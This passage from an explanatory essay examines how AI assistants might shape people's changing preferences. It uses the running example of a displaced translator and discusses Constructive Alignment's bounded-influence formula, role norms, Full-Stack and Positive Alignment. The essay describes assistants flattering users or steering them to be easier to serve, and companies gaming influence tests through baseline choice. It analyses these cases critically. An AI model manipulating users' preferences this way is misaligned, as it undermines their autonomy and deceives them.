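with f set to 0 if the result is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. The p/c term is the value of helping people as insurance against failures. The next term reduces f because people restore some unhelpful copies by mistake, and the last reduces it because the family can repair itself. With a 2% chance of failure and a service that costs 10% of a copy's resources, the formula gives:

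| Accuracy of people's help (s) | AI's repair capacity compared with people's | Share of copies that help people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |

Once the family's repair capacity passes about 20% of people's, the share is zero no matter how accurate people are. So AI's dependence on people is not enough to make it help them. People also have to direct their support to systems that benefit them. Lo and Zhao show that this behaviour may die out, because checking AI systems takes effort and people who don't check can enjoy the same benefits. Even if selection favours some help, that help may be too little to stop the human population from shrinking.

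We can learn very little about wellbeing from the model, because AI benefits people in it only by increasing their numbers. A growing population of miserable people would count as doing better than a contented one that shrank because its members chose to have fewer children. The model would also miss the translator's change from wanting commissions to loving her students. Lo and Zhao treat the habit of checking AI systems as an inherited trait, but people can learn it from each other within a year or pay an agency to do the checking. The model is a reason to doubt that AI's dependence on people will protect them, but it can't show whether people's values are changing for the better.

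### Who has to adapt?

A society can gain on average from a change while a few of its members do most of the adapting. The translator's clients got cheaper translations and her readers got more books, while she lost her trade and spent five years rebuilding her life. AI developers and their customers created the conditions she had to adapt to. An older colleague might have gained less from retraining, with less time left to use it.

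Even when nobody is forced to adapt, those who refuse can end up worse off. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and organisations that resist replacing human work with AI to lose out to those that don't. They also expect AI to become harder to avoid as more of social life takes place through it, until some parts of culture are as hard to enter without AI as the legal system is without a lawyer. Any of the law schools could likewise have ignored the rankings, but only by accepting less money and fewer applicants.

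Suppose a town of 100 people has an advice office with human staff, and a company offers an AI service instead. One person doesn't mind which she uses. The next would pay £1 a month to keep using the office, the next £2, and so on up to £99. Each time someone switches, the office cuts its hours, which makes it £2 a month worse for each person who still uses it. The person who doesn't mind switches first. The office is then £2 worse for the next person, who would have paid only £1 to keep using it, so she switches too. That makes it £4 worse for the person who would have paid £2, and the process continues until everyone has switched.

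Each of them made a free and sensible choice. In a survey five years later, most people in the town might sincerely say they were happy with the AI service. But 99 of the 100 would have preferred everyone to keep the office, and none of them had the chance to choose that. A vote before the first person switched would have shown this preference, whereas the later survey would measure how well people had adapted.

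Votes have drawbacks too. If translators could have vetoed machine translation, they would have kept their trade, but readers who could never have paid for a human translator would have gone without. The town's vote would also bind anyone who preferred the AI service. People affected by a change can have a fair claim to influence its terms without having the right to stop it. The translator could reasonably have asked for some of the money her clients saved, time to retrain, and a say in how publishers labelled machine translations, so that readers who still wanted a human translator could find one.

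## How could AI systems be designed to leave room for good change?

In her first bad year, the translator couldn't decide whether to teach, retrain as a nurse or live on less. Suppose she asks an AI assistant what to do next. Almost any useful answer could affect what she comes to want, so the assistant's designer has to decide what kinds of influence it may have. Researchers have proposed several designs, and her question is a good test of them because she has no settled preference for the assistant to satisfy.

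### Fixed targets and moving ones

The two simplest designs are static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system keeps the aims it had at the end of its training, so it serves what people wanted then. A dynamically aligned system updates its aims as people's preferences change.

A static assistant that kept looking for commissions might also steer the translator away from teaching, because she is easier to serve if she keeps wanting what it already provides. But a fixed aim makes sense for a system with one narrow job that few people would have good reason to change, such as warning people away from buried nuclear waste.

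A dynamic assistant would start helping her to teach as soon as she wanted to, whether that wish came from a trial class she enjoyed, a month of advertisements for teacher training, or the assistant's own flattery. It would also have to choose between conflicting wants that she has at the same time. One Thursday evening she may only want to go to bed, while still holding to her New Year's resolution to apply for a job every week. To keep up with her, the assistant would need to follow her messages, searches and moods, which would threaten her privacy and help the assistant to persuade her.

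Neither design helps much while she is undecided. The static assistant relies on an out-of-date answer, and the dynamic one might treat a passing enthusiasm as a decision.

### Limits on how preferences may develop

Kanwal and Tran propose a design called Constructive Alignment, which limits how an AI system may change people. They treat alignment as a control problem, which in engineering means steering something that keeps changing. They think we can't stop AI systems from influencing people's preferences, so they try to govern that influence.

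They divide a person's preferences into four layers. The translator's might include:

- **Short-term wants**, such as not opening another rejection email.
- **Instrumental goals**, such as finding work that pays the rent.
- **Identity**, such as being a translator.
- **Values**, such as exactness.

The layers can conflict, and a system that serves whichever layer is easiest to observe can undermine the others. For example, hiding the rejection emails would satisfy the translator tonight but make it harder for her to pay the rent.

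Her preferences then develop together with her beliefs and the world around her:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

In the formula, x is the state of the world, θ is her preferences in all four layers, and b is her beliefs about the world. The assistant's action is a, and m is how its designers set up the interaction, such as whether it offers her one suggestion or five. Together, these determine the probability of each possible next state of the world, her preferences and her beliefs.

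The DR-MDP also lets a system's actions change the person, but it combines the person's beliefs and preferences in a single cognitive state. Kanwal and Tran's version separates them, so a designer can distinguish a translator who wants to teach because she has learned that schools are hiring from one who wants to because the assistant flattered her. So far this distinction is only theoretical. The assistant can't observe her preferences or beliefs and has to infer both from what she says and does, but people's answers often vary even when their preferences haven't changed.

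The assistant's task is to improve her wellbeing over the whole period, as well as it can estimate it, while meeting five conditions:

- **Inner coherence.** Conflict between the four layers, added up over time, stays below a set limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** When she looks back at the end, her dissatisfaction with how things went stays below a set limit.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline.
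- **Epistemic integrity.** Her factual errors don't grow, where those errors affect what she wants.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it favours actions that keep her options open.

The last condition would help the undecided translator most. The assistant might suggest a trial class, or a day with a working nurse, before she commits to a course that would use up her savings. Kanwal and Tran also want the assistant to protect her ability to form new beliefs and preferences, since she could have every career open to her and still be unable to imagine wanting most of them. They give no formula for this condition.

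Epistemic integrity would rule out persuading her with false claims. As written, it also requires the assistant to correct false beliefs it didn't cause. If a language school she was counting on closes, for example, the assistant must correct her belief that it is hiring. That is a good result in this case, but no assistant could check every belief that affects what someone wants. The condition also doesn't cover moral disagreement, so it can't settle whether a life of leisure would waste her talent.

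The first two conditions, coherence and reflective endorsement, are easier to meet in bad ways than in good ones. The literary translator who told everyone that her old craft was glorified typing had brought her layers of preference into agreement, and an assistant could achieve coherence by encouraging that view. But a person who changes her life for good reasons may have to spend a year in conflict with herself. Reflective endorsement depends on the preferences a person ends up with, so a system could meet it by changing her until she approved. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a longer period, which would help only if the period began before the system had changed her.

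They call the five conditions "meta-preferences", but the designer sets them, along with every limit, instead of having the assistant learn them from the translator. The translator could reasonably accept more inner conflict than the designer allows, or refuse influence the designer permits.

### How bounded influence works

The third condition does most to prevent manipulation. At each time t, the designer measures the gap between the preferences she is expected to have with the assistant and those she would be expected to have under the baseline:

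Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] with the assistant, E[θₜ] under the baseline)

The letter d stands for some measure of distance. The assistant must then keep within two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is a budget for the total influence over the whole period, and δ is a cap that applies at each step.

As an invented example, let θ be the number of hours a week that the translator would like to work. She starts at 40. Over four years with the assistant, this falls to 24. Suppose the designer allows a gap of at most 5 hours in any year and 20 in total. The table compares the assistant with three possible baselines:

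| | With the assistant | No assistant | A human careers adviser | A rival company's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 36 | 40 | 37 | 35 |
| Year 2 | 32 | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Year 3 | 28 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Year 4 | 24 | 40 | 27 | 20 |
| Largest gap | | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Total gap | | 40 | 7 | 10 |
| Verdict | | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The assistant behaves the same way in each comparison, so whether it passes depends only on the choice of baseline. With the careers adviser as the baseline, an assistant that left her still wanting 40 hours would fail, because the gaps would be 3, 7, 10 and 13 hours. It would count as having influenced her too much, even though it hadn't changed how many hours she wanted.

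The last column shows how companies could misuse the test. If each company compared its assistant with a world where people already used its rivals' assistants, every assistant could pass even if together they changed people a great deal.

Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some cases, while in education the baseline might be a human tutor. They concede that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's present course involves addiction, violence or discrimination. For the translator, the careers adviser seems the fairest baseline, because she could reasonably have had that help. But an adviser paid by a nursing college would give a different baseline, so the designer has to decide what counts as good help before doing the calculation.

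Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast her preferences change, but the formula limits how far they are from the baseline. If the baseline is 40 hours, she could go from wanting 45 hours one year to 35 the next without exceeding the cap. A steady change of 2 hours a year would exceed it in the third year.

The gap counts against the budget again every year, so lasting changes use up more of it than temporary ones. If the assistant helped her settle permanently on 39 hours, the one-hour gap would use up the whole budget of 20 in twenty years. This makes sense for a harmful influence but not for a change she was glad of.

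A third problem is that the formula compares averages. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to leave her wanting 30 hours or 50. The average is 40, the same as the baseline, so the measured influence is zero even though she ends up 10 hours from the baseline either way. A designer could avoid this by comparing the whole range of outcomes.

Bounded influence is less cautious than ParetoUD, which lets any self the translator could become veto a change. It allows some change that her earlier self would oppose, but it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. An hour of change counts the same whether it came from a trial class or from flattery. That distinction has to come from the other four conditions, and reflective endorsement and inner coherence are not reliable enough to provide it.

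### Giving the assistant a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should aim to follow the norms of their social roles rather than to satisfy preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. The assistant would still need to learn what the translator wants, but only to do its job well.

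This approach handles changes in users' preferences more neatly than the static and dynamic designs do. The translator's preferences can change while the standards of good assistance stay the same, much as a careers adviser has the same duties to a client at 25 and at 50. The assistant also has no incentive to make her easier to satisfy, as long as its developer doesn't measure good assistance by how satisfied she is.

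When she asks what to do next, such an assistant would stay neutral between her options. It would not assume that she would choose between careers the way she used to choose between publishers. It could put her values and other people's interests ahead of a passing request. If she angrily asked for help ruining a former client, the assistant might try to talk her out of it or refuse.

People writing the standards still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and they will face Ammann's difficult cases when they do. Even so, writing standards for a role may be easier than finding the right objective. People already have some idea of what a careers adviser owes an undecided client, and they can revise a rule that turns out badly.

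Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the people an AI system affects should negotiate its norms, and that adding up everyone's preferences would be a mistake. In one example, most users say they would enjoy an AI system that could produce copyrighted short stories. A simple count would favour the system, but people might reasonably agree to give copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that agreeing on standards is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, and that self-interested companies are more likely to accept shared standards than to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially.

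People may still fail to agree on norms. If a system has little effect on anyone but its user, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no great harm in letting different people use systems with different norms. The translator could then choose an assistant that challenges her or one that mostly listens. If a system affects other people more, developers could follow norms that people would accept if they negotiated. But somebody has to work out what those norms are, and a company that does this itself may conclude that everyone would have agreed to the norms it already wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that fair agreement also needs political institutions, including democratic bodies with real authority over AI systems.

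### Helping people to flourish

Some researchers want assistants to take a more active part in helping people live well. They have to answer the objection that this is paternalistic, because the assistant or its developer would decide what is good for people and steer them towards it.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to align institutions and AI systems together. They worry that a company reduces a person's wish for meaningful connection to a count of daily users, and that its investors then reduce that count to revenue. They propose "thick models of value", which record why a value matters to someone and how it relates to her other values, instead of only ranking her options.

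If the translator said she wanted to feel useful again, such an assistant might ask what she paid attention to when her work went well. She might say she noticed whether a sentence was exact, or whether an English reader could hear the author's voice. The assistant could then look for other work where she could pay attention to similar things.

Edelman and colleagues also draw on philosophical accounts of when a new value improves on an old one. The new value might add something the old one left out, or help a person choose when two values conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, might use respect for the other person to decide which should come first. If the translator came to care about what her students could learn, she might use that to decide when to correct every mistake and when to let one pass. An assistant could treat this as growth without assuming that every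 change is an improvement.

Researchers have tested one method of this kind, Moral Graph Elicitation, with people. A language model interviews participants about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks them to reflect on what they would focus on in deciding. Someone who began by citing the Bible might end up caring whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judge which values would make a person wiser in that situation. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

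That is encouraging evidence about fairness, but it doesn't show whether the interview discovered people's values or changed them. The method also filters out slogans and things people want only as a means to something else. Someone who sincerely lives by a slogan could object that the researchers have decided what she may value. Edelman and colleagues say their approach constrains only the form of values and leaves people to choose the content, but here constraining the form also affects the content. They list as an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

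They also suggest changing how AI companies earn money. An intermediary could negotiate for thousands of users and pay a company according to how much its assistant had contributed to their lives, judged by their own values. The company would then have less reason to keep the translator talking. But it would profit from anything that raised its score, including making her easier to please, so the intermediary would need a measure that the assistant couldn't influence.

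In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) compare current alignment research to a psychology that studies only illness. They want developers to support human flourishing as well as prevent harm, and describe ways to do this at every stage of development. For instance, developers could include more examples of wise and helpful conversation in the training data, or give an assistant a long-term memory that distinguishes a user's lasting projects from her impulses.

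Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, take the charge of paternalism seriously. They answer that users should authorise the guidance. People go to a lawyer or doctor for judgment as well as obedience, and still make the final choice themselves. Similarly, the translator could ask her assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, or choose an assistant that just follows instructions.

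Consent answers part of the objection, but an assistant that resists short-term wants could also block good change. Suppose the translator tells the assistant in January that her long-term goal is to return to literary translation. In March she enjoys a trial class and wants to take on more teaching. This could be a distraction from her goal or the start of a better one, and she might not know which yet. The assistant should ask her and accept her answer, even if it conflicts with what she said in January.

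In a related proposal from 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the trial of AI companions, and several co-authors called for "socioaffective alignment". They argue that a person's preferences develop through their relationship with an AI system, and that the system should support their basic psychological needs, including autonomy and connection with other people. When the translator is undecided and lonely, such an assistant might encourage her to talk to former colleagues as well as to it. It would become paternalistic if it cut their conversations short because it had decided that she needed human company. It could avoid this by telling her its concern and letting her decide how often they talk.

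### What exists so far

Companies already use part of the role-based approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF works this way in effect, and so does Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and the developer then trains it on the revisions. The other designs are less advanced, at least as their proponents describe them:

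| Design | What exists |
|---|---|
| Constructive Alignment | A mathematical sketch, with no working system or experiment |
| Role norms | Training methods in wide use, but no long-term test of how assistants handle changes in users' values |
| Full-Stack Alignment | A test of Moral Graph Elicitation, with most of the programme still theoretical |
| Positive Alignment | Early benchmarks, mostly of answers to single questions |
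| Socioaffective alignment | A proposal, with related evidence from trials of AI companions |

Laukkonen and colleagues say that researchers need to follow users over time to learn whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent. Meanwhile, researchers could check whether a user who completes a task with help is also learning to do it alone. The translator, for example, might plan her first lessons with the assistant and her tenth without it. The result would be good evidence about her skills, but it wouldn't show whether she had been right to choose teaching.

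Bounded influence may be the easiest of Kanwal and Tran's conditions to test. Researchers could recruit people who had lost their trades and randomly give each of them either an AI assistant or a human careers adviser. Every year, they could ask both groups how they would choose between the same imaginary jobs. The difference between the groups' average answers would estimate how much the assistant influenced its group as a whole, compared with the adviser.
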